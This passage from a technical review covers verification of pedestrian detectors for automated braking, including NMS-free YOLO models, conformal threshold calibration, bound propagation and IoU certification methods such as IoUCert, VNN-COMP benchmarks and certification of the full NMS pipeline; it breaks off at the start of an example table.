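The drawback of this rule is larger boxes. Two pedestrians 30 pixels apart become one box 130 pixels wide, so the tracker receives one object instead of two. A single badly placed candidate can stretch the output box. Lowering the confidence threshold lets in more candidates, so existing boxes grow and new ones appear. Cheng uses the rule only in a critical area near the vehicle and counts false alarms there as a performance problem. Treating false alarms this way would not suit SMIRK, whose developers list braking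 when nothing is there as a hazard.

### Detectors without NMS

Some networks learn to output one box per object. Hosang and colleagues argue that this requires training that penalises double detections and a network that processes neighbouring candidates together instead of scoring each one independently.

DETR, a transformer-based detector, outputs a fixed number of predictions, and its training matches each real object to exactly one of them. YOLOv10 trains a one-to-many head, which learns from several correct candidates per object, alongside a one-to-one head, which learns from a single candidate. Only the one-to-one head runs at inference.

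YOLO26 keeps both heads. Jocher and colleagues explain that, during training, the one-to-one head first selects seven good candidates for each object and then keeps one. In use, this head outputs at most 300 boxes per image. The one-to-many head outputs 8,400 candidates and needs NMS, but it is slightly more accurate. Ultralytics reports a gain of 0.6 to 0.8 mAP points across the five model sizes, for example 57.5 against 56.9 for the largest.

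Chakrabarty (2026) argues in *YOLO26* that removing NMS makes processing time constant regardless of how many objects are in view, which would help meet a frame-rate requirement. However, the review relies entirely on Ultralytics' published material, and Chakrabarty attributes a 43% speed-up on CPUs to the removal of NMS. Jocher and colleagues give 43% as the maximum speed-up of the smallest YOLO26 model over the smallest YOLO11 model, and those models also differ in other ways.

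Removing NMS eliminates one cause of object disappearance, because no later rule can delete a pedestrian's box when a neighbouring box scores higher. The rest of the verification problem is then in the network. To show that the pedestrian stays on the list, it is enough to show that some candidate covers the pedestrian, scores above the confidence threshold and is among the 300 that the head returns.

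A network with a one-to-one head has to suppress duplicates itself. It has to give very different scores to two candidates that cover almost the same pixels, so a small change in the image may move the high score from one candidate to the other or leave both below the threshold. An engineer can calculate from the boxes when NMS will merge two people into one detection, but the one-to-one head's rule is in the trained weights, so finding out when it merges two people takes tests or a proof about the whole network.

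### Low-scoring boxes and existing tracks

A system can use different confidence thresholds for different purposes. ByteTrack, a tracker that builds on SORT's matching idea, uses a high threshold and a low one. It first matches existing tracks to high-scoring boxes, then tries to match the remaining tracks to low-scoring boxes. It discards any low-scoring boxes left unmatched. Only a high-scoring box can start a new track.

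A pedestrian's box might score 0.62, 0.58, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.66 in five frames, with a high threshold of 0.5 and a low one of 0.1. A tracker that accepts only boxes above 0.5 would miss the pedestrian for two frames in a row and, at SORT's retention age of one frame, delete the track. ByteTrack can use the two low-scoring boxes to keep the track. A pedestrian who never scores above 0.5 still gets no track, so the low threshold does not help the tracker report a new pedestrian by its deadline. A claim about this kind of chain has to specify which threshold it concerns.

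Using low-scoring boxes doesn't by itself make tracking reliable. Dimitrovski and colleagues combined a YOLO26 detector with ByteTrack to count apples on video. The count error ranged from 6.2% to 51.6% between test sequences, and tracking was most stable when the camera viewed the row of trees from the side.

### Setting the threshold for a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal risk control picks the threshold from data so that an average loss stays below a chosen limit α. It needs n labelled calibration images that played no part in training. It also needs a loss for each image that lies between 0 and B and never rises as the threshold falls. If the loss L is the share of an image's pedestrians that the detector misses, B is 1. The method takes the highest threshold for which

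(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the worst possible loss on the next image, which is 1 in this example. Suppose there are 999 calibration images with one pedestrian each, and α is 5%. The losses plus 1 can total at most 50, so the detector may miss at most 49 pedestrians. Suppose it misses 61 at a threshold of 0.50, 52 at 0.40 and 49 at 0.36. If 0.36 is the highest threshold with no more than 49 misses, the method chooses it. The expected miss rate on a new image from the same source is then at most 5%. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the same 999 images would be just enough, provided the detector missed no pedestrians.

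This guarantee is weaker than one that holds with a stated confidence. The 5% limit applies to an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can lead to a threshold that misses more. The average is also over images, so if 4% of the images show rain, the detector could miss every pedestrian in the rain and still meet the limit.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended the method to three settings: the confidence threshold, a margin around each box and a set of possible classes for each box. The margin and the class set depend on which boxes pass the threshold, and ordinary conformal risk control handles only one setting. Their method, SeqCRC, has two steps:

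1. It calculates two confidence thresholds. One includes the extra B and applies to new images. The other leaves B out, is equal or slightly higher, and serves only in the next step.
2. Using the higher threshold, it finds the smallest margin and the smallest class sets that keep their own losses within their limits. Each of these limits must exceed the limit from the first step by at least B/(n + 1).

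Adding the limits on the average position and class losses gives a joint guarantee. If each limit is 10%, the larger of the two losses is at most 20% on average.

The SeqCRC experiments used 5,000 COCO images, half for calibration and half for testing, with an NMS threshold of 0.5. The table shows results for limits of 3% on the confidence step and 10% each on position and class. The last two rows give the size of the corrected box relative to the original, as an average ratio of side lengths.

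| Loss | Limit | DETR: loss | DETR: output | YOLOv8: loss | YOLOv8: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image has fewer boxes than objects | 0.03 | 0.027 | 24.0 boxes per image | 0.022 | 15.4 boxes per image |
| Share of boxes lacking | 0.03 | 0.026 | 14.4 boxes per image | 0.031 | 10.1 boxes per image |
| Share of objects not fully inside their box | 0.10 | 0.105 | 1.3 times | 0.096 | 3.9 times |
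| Share of object area outside the box | 0.10 | 0.098 | 1.0 times | 0.100 | 2.6 times |

The losses stay close to their limits, and Andéol and colleagues attribute small excesses like these to sampling. But the losses in the first two rows only count boxes, so an image with three pedestrians and three boxes on lamp posts has a loss of zero. The loss in the third row is the closest to a miss rate, but YOLOv8's boxes must be almost four times as long on each side to meet its limit, and boxes that large would be of little use to a planner. Even in the third row, the matching can pair one box with two real objects.

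The method also doesn't limit false alarms, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold falls, and precision can go up or down. Each row shows the best combination of the other choices, and many combinations gave boxes as large as the whole image. COCO's validation images may also have been used to select the networks, which Andéol and colleagues acknowledge could break their assumptions.

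### Why neighbouring video frames break the guarantee

The proof requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Andéol and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the images are independent and come from the same distribution. Under either assumption, the new image is as likely as any calibration image to be the hardest of the n + 1, which justifies dividing by n + 1.

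Neighbouring video frames are not exchangeable with a frame from a new encounter. They show the same person against nearly the same background, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next much more likely. Suppose one pedestrian in twenty is a hard case who always scores below 0.5, and everyone else always scores above it. A team wants a miss rate of at most 1% and calibrates on 1,000 frames, 50 from each of 20 pedestrians. The chance that none of the 20 is a hard case is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If none is, the detector misses nobody at 0.5, so the method chooses a threshold of 0.5 or higher, and the car misses at least 5% of the pedestrians it meets. This alone brings the expected miss rate to at least 0.36 × 5%, or 1.8%, nearly twice the limit. With 1,000 independent frames, about 50 would show a hard case, and the method would almost certainly choose a lower threshold.

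One remedy is to treat each encounter with a pedestrian as a single sample. *Zephyron* similarly proposes measuring recall over predefined encounters instead of over every frame. For the braking requirement, the loss could be 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in more than 3 of the 14 frames, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold only adds boxes to the output of greedy NMS, so it never increases this loss. This method needs far more footage, because a limit of 1% requires at least 99 independent encounters with no failures. Footage of 20 pedestrians is too little, however many frames each one appears in.

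## Proving that a predicted box stays in place in one frame

A calibrated threshold limits the average miss rate over many encounters but guarantees nothing about any particular image. A proof covers one image and every altered version of it in a perturbation set. To prove that a pedestrian's box stays in place, a verifier first calculates how far each edge can move across that set, then uses those limits to calculate the lowest IoU the box can have with the true one. General-purpose tools already do the first calculation for many networks, so much of the recent work on detectors concerns the second.

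### Bound propagation on a tiny network

Suppose a network takes a single number x, the change in an image's brightness, which can be anything from −1 to 1. It outputs the position of a box's left edge in pixels. The network has two neurons with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

u = ReLU(x + 3)

v = ReLU(2x + 1)

left edge = 50 + u − v

For the original image x is 0, so u is 3, v is 1 and the edge is at 52. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest method, carries a lowest and a highest value through each step:

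1. x + 3 lies between 2 and 4, and 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3.
2. ReLU leaves the first range alone and cuts the second to 0 to 3.
3. The edge is at least 50 + 2 − 3 = 49 and at most 50 + 4 − 0 = 54.

The true range is 51 to 52.5. The calculated range is sound because it contains the true one, but it is more than three times as wide. Step 3 pairs the lowest u with the highest v, but no single image produces both, because u is lowest at x = −1 and v is highest at x = 1. In a real network, this kind of error builds up from layer to layer.

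Linear bound propagation reduces the error by carrying formulas in x instead of plain numbers. The formula for u is exact, because x + 3 is always positive. The graph of v has a bend at x = −0.5, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line, 1.5x + 1.5, joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can be s(2x + 1) for any slope s from 0 to 1. Substituting them gives

left edge ≥ 53 + x − (1.5x + 1.5) = 51.5 − 0.5x, which is at least 51

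left edge ≤ 53 + x − s(2x + 1)

With s = 1, the second line is 52 − x, which is at most 53. With s = 0.5, x cancels, giving an exact bound of 52.5.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the main methods by running time. IBP is the fastest and loosest. DeepPoly substitutes linear formulas back through the network in one pass. α-CROWN also tunes the slopes by gradient descent, so it takes longer but gives the tightest bounds of the three. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem. Splitting the example at x = −0.5 gives two halves in which v has no bend, so the linear bounds are exact in both. This method, called branch and bound, takes up much of the running time of a complete verifier, meaning one that always finds an answer given enough time.

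### Why overlap is hard to bound

These methods suit networks made of weighted sums and simple activation functions. The path from a detector's last layer to an IoU contains other operations. Many detectors do not output edges at all. They output offsets from an anchor, a preset box at a fixed place in the image. For YOLOv2, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, give the decoding as

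centre = (σ(o₀) + p₀) · s

width = p₂ · exp(o₂) · s

The network outputs o₀ and o₂, p₀ and p₂ come from the anchor, and s is the size of a grid cell in pixels. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. YOLOv3 uses the square of 2σ(o₂) in place of the exponential. The left and right edges are each half the width from the centre.

The IoU calculation then takes the larger of the two left edges and the smaller of the two right edges to find the shared area, multiplies widths by heights, and divides. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification for Object Detection* that the resulting function is not convex, concave or piecewise linear. Elboher and colleagues add that most verifiers don't support dividing one variable quantity by another. A verifier can put linear bounds on each operation in turn, but each step loses some precision.

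### Interval bounds on IoU

Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wanted to show that a runway detector stays stable during a landing approach (the 2025 conference version of their paper is titled *VerifIoU*). The property to prove is that, for every image in the perturbation set, the highest-scoring box has an IoU of at least t with the true box. Their networks output the four edges of one box directly, so there are no anchors to decode. An existing tool, Auto-LiRPA, bounds each edge, and a second program converts the four intervals into an interval for the IoU.

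Take a true box with corners (0,0) and (100,100), and suppose the first step shows that every edge stays within 10 pixels of its true position. The left edge is then between −10 and 10 and the right edge between 90 and 110, and likewise for the top and bottom. The simpler of their two methods, Vanilla_IoU, applies interval arithmetic to each operation:

1. The predicted box is 80 to 120 pixels wide and equally high, so its area is between 6,400 and 14,400.
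2. The shared region starts at the larger of 0 and the predicted left edge, so between 0 and 10, and ends between 90 and 100. It is 80 to 100 pixels wide and high, with an area between 6,400 and 10,000.
3. The union is 10,000 plus the predicted area minus the shared area. It lies between 10,000 + 6,400 − 10,000 = 6,400 and 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000.
4. The IoU lies between 6,400/18,000 = 0.36 and 10,000/6,400 = 1.56.

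An IoU can't exceed 1. The lower bound is too low to prove a threshold of 0.5 because, as in the tiny network, it combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest.

Their other method, Optimal_IoU, avoids this. Cohen and colleagues show that, as long as the boxes overlap, moving an edge towards its true position raises the IoU wherever the other edges are. The IoU is therefore highest when each edge is as close to its true position as its interval allows, which gives 1 in the example. The lowest IoU occurs when every edge is at one end of its interval, so the method only has to check 16 boxes. The smallest, 80 by 80 pixels, has an IoU of 6,400/10,000 = 0.64, and the largest has 10,000/14,400 = 0.69. The others score between 0.66 and 0.70, so the lower bound is 0.64 and the proof succeeds at a threshold of 0.5. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge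 could pass the right one, the lower bound is 0.

The March 2024 paper's printed formula for the simpler method has a plus sign before the shared area in the denominator where there should be a minus, so implementers should derive the formula from the definition of IoU.

The runway test used 40 synthetic images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, scaled to 256 by 256 pixels. The network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers. White noise changes each pixel independently, while brightness and contrast changes affect all pixels together. The table shows the share of boxes proven to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 when the box edges are bounded with CROWN, a linear method like DeepPoly.

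| Change to the image | Size | Vanilla_IoU | Optimal_IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The bounds on the box edges mattered just as much. With CROWN-IBP, which needs less computation but gives looser bounds, Optimal_IoU proved that 8.3% of the boxes stay in place at a noise level of 0.0004, instead of 97.2%. With IBP alone it proved none. The IoU step took a negligible share of the computing time, so there was little reason to use the simpler version of it.

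The perturbations are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step of an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a white noise level of 0.0008 is less than the rounding error in an ordinary image file. The brightness changes, of up to about two steps, are closer to what a camera might produce, but still far smaller than the change a passing cloud causes.

Cohen and colleagues also looked at a whole landing approach. Under a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in one frame, and they conclude that the network is unstable when the aircraft is far from the runway. A low bound alone doesn't prove instability, because a loose method can also give a low bound for a stable network. They leave open the distance from which the detector should have to be stable and the IoU it should have to keep.

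Cohen and colleagues also tried to extend the result to a second stage. In a landing system designed by the company Daedalean, one network finds the runway and another locates the runway's corners in a crop around the detected box. Another team had verified a network for the second task. The first stage tolerated white noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on every test image and the second only 10⁻⁸, so Cohen and colleagues take the smaller figure for the pair and call the combination naive. The crop also moves when the box moves, so the second proof would have to cover every crop that the first network might produce, not only noise on a fixed one.

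### Overlap as extra layers of the network

Elboher and colleagues, whose definitions of misdetection, misclassification and overdetection the requirement can build on, left the verifier alone and changed the network. They add layers after the detector's output that calculate the shared area A_I and the union A_U, and then rewrite the IoU condition without a division:

IoU > τ is the same as A_I − τ · A_U > 0

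The left-hand side is the value of a single neuron, and a standard verifier only has to show that this value stays positive. In the example above with τ = 0.5, the worst box gives 6,400 − 0.5 × 10,000 = 1,400, so the condition holds.

Rewriting the condition doesn't by itself make the bounds tighter. Interval arithmetic on the same formula gives 6,400 − 0.5 × 18,000 = −2,600, which is negative and so doesn't prove the condition. Elboher and colleagues describe the condition as needing only subtraction and multiplication by a known number. That is true of the last layer, but the verifier still has to bound each area, which is the product of a width and a height that both depend on the image.

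The encoding lets the verifier apply the rest of its methods to the condition. Suppose a brightness change can only push a 100-pixel-wide box sideways as a whole, by up to 10 pixels. The left and right edges then move together, so the IoU never falls below 90/110, or about 0.82. An interval method that bounds the four coordinates separately loses that link and has to allow for a box that is 20 pixels too narrow, with an IoU of 0.80. A verifier that traces the condition back to the image can keep some of the link, and it can also search for an altered image that breaks the condition.

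Elboher and colleagues trained small detectors on three datasets (digits on a black background, LARD runways and German traffic signs). They ran the queries in α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN. For misclassification, they run two queries per image, one on the overlap and one on the class, and report success only if both hold. The tool tries a quick attack first, then a fast incomplete proof, and starts the slow complete search only if neither is conclusive.

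The comparison with Cohen and colleagues' interval method, using a limit of five minutes per query, came out as follows:

| Method | Digits: proven | Digits: counterexample found | Runways: proven | Runways: counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal_IoU with CROWN-IBP | 240 | 0 | 263 | 0 |
| Extra layers in α,β-CROWN | 183 | 240 | 135 | 259 |

Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method settles about 70% more queries than the interval method. All of that advantage comes from counterexamples, which the interval method can't produce. The interval method proved more images robust on both datasets and took about 0.01 seconds per query, compared with 1.6 to 2.7 seconds for theirs. The comparison leaves out Cohen and colleagues' strongest combination, Optimal_IoU with full CROWN, which did not support the perturbation sizes in this experiment. In the Airbus experiments, that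 combination proved 97.2% of the runway boxes, compared with 8.3% for the version with CROWN-IBP.

The runway figures need care for other reasons. The text gives 434 settled queries, but the table's entries add up to 394, and the row's total is 40 short of the other methods'. The runway detector's mean IoU was only 0.52 on unaltered images. With τ at 0.5, some of its boxes were probably below the threshold before any perturbation. A "counterexample" for such an image only shows that the detector was already wrong.

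The results depend heavily on τ. For traffic signs at a perturbation of 0.01, the number of counterexamples among 100 images rose from 4 to 28 to 58 as τ went from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.0001, the number of proven images fell from 100 to 84 to 55. The usual value of 0.5 is lenient for a braking system, because a box with the right width but half the right height has an IoU of 0.5 and would double the distance that a single-camera system estimates from the height.

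### IoUCert: keeping the centre and the width

The networks in both studies are much simpler than deployed detectors. IoUCert, from the company Safe Intelligence and Imperial College London, is a method for anchor-based detectors, and its main idea concerns the decoding step.

Suppose the network's offsets put a box's centre between 45 and 55 and its width between 90 and 110. The left edge is then between 45 − 55 = −10 and 55 − 45 = 10, and the right edge between 90 and 110. These are the same intervals as in the earlier example, where the lowest IoU was 0.64. But that result came from a box with edges at 10 and 90, which is 80 pixels wide, and this network can't produce a box narrower than 90. Converting the centre and width to edge intervals loses this limit on the width.

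IoUCert keeps it as constraints on the edges:

90 ≤ left + right ≤ 110 (twice the centre)

90 ≤ right − left ≤ 110 (the width)

The conversion from offsets to these limits loses nothing. Each decoding formula always rises as its offset rises, so the lowest and highest offsets give the lowest and highest centre and width exactly. The problem is then to find the extreme values of the IoU over all edge positions that satisfy the constraints. Brückner and colleagues prove that it is enough to check a fixed list of points. For the left and right edges these are:

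- the 4 corners of the allowed region;
- 8 points where a boundary of the region meets a true edge;
- the true box's own pair of edges.

That makes 13 candidates for left and right and another 13 for top and bottom, so 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The program discards any that break the constraints or don't form a valid box, and calculates the IoU of the rest. The number of combinations is the same for every network, so the computation per box in this step is constant.

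In the example, several candidates coincide, leaving five distinct pairs for left and right: (0, 90), (10, 100), (−10, 100), (0, 110) and (0, 100). If the same limits apply vertically, the lowest IoU is 8,100/10,000 = 0.81, for a 90-by-90 box inside the true one. For the same network output, Vanilla_IoU guarantees 0.36, Optimal_IoU guarantees 0.64 and IoUCert guarantees 0.81. If the required IoU were 0.7, only IoUCert would succeed without splitting the problem further.

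If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, a developer whose requirement is in metres could prove a limit on that height without using IoU.

IoUCert also improves the linear lower bound on LeakyReLU, the activation function in YOLOv3, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Earlier work always used that factor as the slope of the lower bound. IoUCert uses a slope of 1 when the positive part of the input range is longer than the negative part. For a range of −2 to 5 and a factor of 0.1, this reduces the area between the upper and lower bounds from 15.75 to 6.3.

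### What IoUCert proved

Brückner and colleagues built IoUCert into Venus, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound, and tested it on four networks:

- SSD, a single-pass detector with 11.3 million parameters, trained on LARD at 128 by 128 pixels;
- a simplified YOLOv2 from the VNN-COMP 2023 contest, trained on everyday photographs;
- two YOLOv3-tiny models with 8.7 million parameters each, trained on LARD at 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 pixels.

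The IoUCert experiments used 50 single-object images for each network. For the SSD and YOLOv3 models, these were drawn at random from images the detector already handled correctly. The table gives the number of these images for which IoUCert proved that the detection holds throughout the perturbation set. Each perturbation has its own size scale, so a brightness change of 0.3 and a blur of 0.3 are not comparable.

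| Network | Change | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Brightness | 48 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD | Contrast | 49 | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| YOLOv2 | Brightness | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| YOLOv2 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 48 | 36 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 28 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Horizontal motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
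| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 12 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Horizontal motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Almost every image not counted in the table has a definite answer. Only three queries ran out of time, all for SSD at a brightness change of 0.5. At 0.3, IoUCert proved 9 images, and each of the other 41 has a brightness change within the limit that makes the detector fail. These failures are more informative than unfinished proofs because a developer can look at those images and retrain the detector.

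The larger YOLOv3 model is more accurate than the smaller one, with an mAP of 98.8% against 86.6% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. But it is less robust to large brightness changes, with 12 images proven robust at a change of 1.0, against 28 for the smaller model.

The shares are uncertain because they come from only 50 images. If 48 of 50 randomly chosen images are robust, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all correctly detected images is about 86% to 99.5%. The figures also leave out images that the detector gets wrong to begin with.

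These perturbation sets are also much simpler than white noise. A brightness change moves all the pixels together, so one number describes each altered image, as in the tiny network. Verifiers can then split the range of that number into pieces, a method that Brückner and colleagues note works well when few inputs vary. Independent noise on every pixel of a 128-by-128 colour image would vary 49,152 numbers, and verifiers usually split on neurons instead. IoUCert's published results include no white noise, so they can't be compared directly with the noise levels in Cohen and colleagues' table.

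The proofs apply to modified versions of SSD and YOLOv3, in which Brückner and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, which a verifier can only bound approximately, while average pooling is a weighted sum, which a verifier can represent exactly. When they trained the 64-by-64 YOLOv3 both ways, accuracy was nearly the same, with a COCO-style mAP of 40.9% for average pooling and 41.7% for max pooling. At a brightness change of 0.3, IoUCert proved all 50 images for the average-pooling model in a mean time of 56 seconds. For the max-pooling model it proved 15, found 2 failures and ran out of time on 33, with a mean time of 1,602 seconds. A manufacturer who wants these proofs would have to deploy the average-pooling version.

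Two further settings limit what the proofs cover. IoUCert treats post-processing as a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring box, so an extra false box elsewhere in the image doesn't count as a failure. The SSD detector also accepts boxes with scores as low as 0.15, so its proofs don't carry over to a car that uses a higher threshold, such as SMIRK's.

Computing time is another constraint. SSD queries at a brightness change of 0.1 took 731 seconds on average on a computer with a high-end graphics card. At that rate, checking the 14 frames of the braking example one by one would take almost three hours for one recorded approach.

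#### Do tighter IoU bounds help?

On SSD with a brightness change of 0.02, IoUCert's IoU intervals were more than 50% tighter than the older ones from Cohen and colleagues. Where the older interval was wider than 0.5, the tighter bounds eliminated more than 95% of the subproblems the verifier would otherwise have had to explore.

But when Brückner and colleagues put both sets of bounds into the same verifier, overall performance was about the same. At a brightness change of 0.05 on SSD, IoUCert's bounds reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,236 to 1,192, but the average time rose from 390 to 405 seconds. On SSD, IoUCert's bounds reduced the time by at most 5.4% and increased it by at most 4.8%.

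Their explanation is a simple trade. Suppose the search with the older bounds has n subproblems. The tighter bound costs an extra time d on each one and avoids s of them, and each avoided subproblem would have taken time c. The saving is then roughly

s · c − n · d

The tighter bounds avoid so few subproblems that the extra computation cancels the benefit. The 50% improvement covers all of the detector's boxes, but only boxes that might score highest affect the answer, which probably explains why the tighter bounds avoid so few subproblems.

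The experiments suggest that IoUCert could handle SSD and YOLOv3 mainly because of the average pooling, and I expect the one-number perturbations and the fast branch and bound helped too. The 169-point calculation was probably not the reason, since the older IoU bounds did almost as well in the same program. A team building its own verification tool would probably benefit sooner from replacing max pooling than from improving the IoU formula.

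### Detector problems in the verification contest

VNN-COMP has included detectors for several years, but they are a small part of it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems, according to Ladner and colleagues. Two of those benchmarks use YOLO networks, and together they make up about 3% of the problems. The yolo_2023 benchmark has 72 problems with an average time limit of five minutes each, and it was in the regular track, which means that at least half of the participants voted to include it. The cctsdb_yolo_2023 benchmark has 39 problems in which only two input numbers vary, and it was in the extended track for less popular benchmarks.

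Brückner and colleagues object that the contest's detector queries target particular anchor boxes and class predictions and don't assess the whole detection pipeline. The yolo_2023 property requires a box to keep its confidence but doesn't limit its position, so a box could slide halfway off the pedestrian and still satisfy the property if its score stayed high. A tool's contest score on yolo_2023 is therefore evidence that it can handle a detector's layers, but not that it can prove a box stays in place. IoUCert reuses the contest's YOLOv2 network but replaces the property with one on the class, score and IoU of the winning box.

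The contest's old file format could not express many conditions, which was part of the difficulty. Its successor, VNN-LIB 2.0, came out in 2026 and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property. This should make it possible to write the decoding and the IoU condition into the problem instead of adding layers to the network. Support is still incomplete, and tools fell back to the old format when they could not handle a construct.

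The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples, which matters for proofs close to a threshold. Verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and two programs can round differently. In 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got its points, but the result didn't count against another tool that claimed a proof. A detector in a car may run in lower precision than either program, so its rounding errors can be larger. A team that needs an IoU of 0.5 would do well to prove a somewhat higher value and then rerun the borderline images on the car's hardware.

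## Proving that an object survives thresholding and suppression

IoUCert's proofs concern the highest-scoring box in an image with one object. A tracker receives the boxes left after the confidence threshold and NMS, and a proof about one box does not automatically carry over to that list. NMS compares boxes with each other, so it can remove an unchanged box when a neighbouring box's score rises.

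Suppose a pedestrian's true box has corners (0,0) and (100,100), and a verifier has proved that, on every image in the perturbation set, box G coincides with the true box and scores at least 0.70. The confidence threshold is 0.25, the NMS threshold is 0.45, and a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box to match it. Box K has the same size but lies 35 pixels to the right. On some of the altered images, K scores 0.72 while G scores 0.70. The IoU of G and K is 65/135, or 0.48, so NMS keeps K and deletes G. K's IoU with the true box is also 0.48, which is too low for a match. This is an object disappearance, even though the proof about G is correct.

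The YOLO property in VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, applies to the raw output, so it would still hold here.

The jump in the output also makes ordinary bound propagation imprecise. The left edge of the surviving box is at 0 or 35, depending on which box is kept. A sound interval for that edge must contain both values, so it is at least 35 pixels wide however small the perturbation is. Methods that handle post-processing therefore work out which boxes could end up on the list and check that each one is acceptable, instead of calculating the output directly.

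### The single-object shortcut

IoUCert only has to determine which box has the highest score. Bound propagation gives a range for each box's score, and these ranges often overlap, so more than one box may be able to score highest. Brückner and colleagues therefore keep every box whose upper score bound exceeds the highest lower bound among all boxes.

In their example, one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. Both stay candidates because their upper bounds exceed 0.7, the highest lower bound. A third box with a range of 0.3 to 0.6 would drop out because it would always score lower than the second box. The winning score is at least 0.7, so the winning box would always pass a score threshold of 0.6, even though the first box's score can fall to 0.5.

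IoUCert then bounds the IoU of each candidate. It reports the image as robust only if every candidate overlaps the true box enough and has the right class, and the winning score is certain to pass the threshold. If every candidate fails, the image is not robust. In mixed cases the verifier splits the problem, which narrows the score ranges and usually leaves fewer candidates.

This shortcut relies on post-processing always keeping the highest-scoring box, provided that box passes the confidence threshold. The argument works for object disappearance under NMS, because no box outscores the top one and so none can delete it. If the top box always matches the pedestrian, the pedestrian stays on the list.

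Brückner and colleagues go further and say that the simplification loses no generality. But they define a correct result as exactly one output box, and a detector whose top box is correct can still output a second box, for example on a lamp post.

The shortcut does not work with several objects. If two pedestrians stand far apart and their boxes score 0.9 and 0.8, a proof about the top box covers only one of them. The shortcut can also fail an image needlessly. If a false box on a lamp post scores 0.95, it becomes the top box and the check fails, although NMS would keep the pedestrian's box as well. Brückner and colleagues leave NMS with multiple objects to future work.

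### A method that includes NMS

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, handle images with many objects and full-size YOLO networks, but their guarantee is statistical. For each object, they aim to show with 98% confidence that at least 98% of noisy versions of the image still produce a final box of the right class with enough overlap.

They begin by replacing the NMS procedure with three rules that its output always satisfies:

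1. Every box on the final list scores at least the confidence threshold.
2. If a box scores at least the confidence threshold but is not on the final list, then the list contains a box of the same class that scores at least as high and whose IoU with the missing box is at least the NMS threshold.
3. Any two boxes of the same class on the final list have an IoU below the NMS threshold.

These rules let a verifier reason about the final list without following the loop that produces it.

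#### Sampling the output ranges

Bounding every layer of a full-size YOLO would take too much memory, so Liu and colleagues treat the network as a black box. They add random noise to the image, run the detector and record how much each output value changes.

For each output number, the method stores the largest change from the original image's output across the first 30,000 noisy copies. These changes set the relative widths of the ranges. The method then uses another 5,000 copies to find the smallest single factor that stretches all the ranges enough to contain the outputs for these copies too. For example, if a box's score changes by at most 0.040 in the first batch and 0.041 in the second, the score needs a factor of 1.025. If the box's left edge moves by at most 2.0 pixels in the first batch and 2.1 in the second, the edge needs a factor of 1.05. The method applies 1.05 to both, which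 gives ranges of ±0.042 and ±2.1 pixels.

Using a single factor keeps the number of samples manageable. Their formula requires 2,007 copies in the second batch for a 99% guarantee at 99% confidence, no matter how many numbers the network outputs. The standard sampling method they compare against, which they call RCPN, would estimate a separate limit for each of 25,200 boxes and need more than 11 million samples for the same final guarantee. By direct calculation, the 5,000 copies they use in the second batch would support a guarantee above 99.9%.

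#### The safe set

The next step looks for a box that bad neighbours can't remove. A box belongs to the safe set if both of these conditions hold for every output within the sampled ranges:

- The box has the right class, passes the confidence threshold and overlaps the true box enough.
- No badly placed box of the same class can delete it. Such a box would have to pass the confidence threshold, score at least as high, overlap the safe box by at least the NMS threshold, and overlap the true box too little.

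The object survives if the safe set contains at least one box. For any output in the ranges, NMS either keeps a given safe box, which matches the object, or deletes it. If NMS deletes it, by rule 2 the final list contains a box that overlaps the safe box and has an equal or higher score. Badly placed boxes can't delete safe ones, so this box also matches the object.

The following example has three pedestrian boxes of the same size as the true box, each shifted sideways by a varying amount. The thresholds are the same as before.

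| Box | Shift in pixels | Score range | IoU with the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
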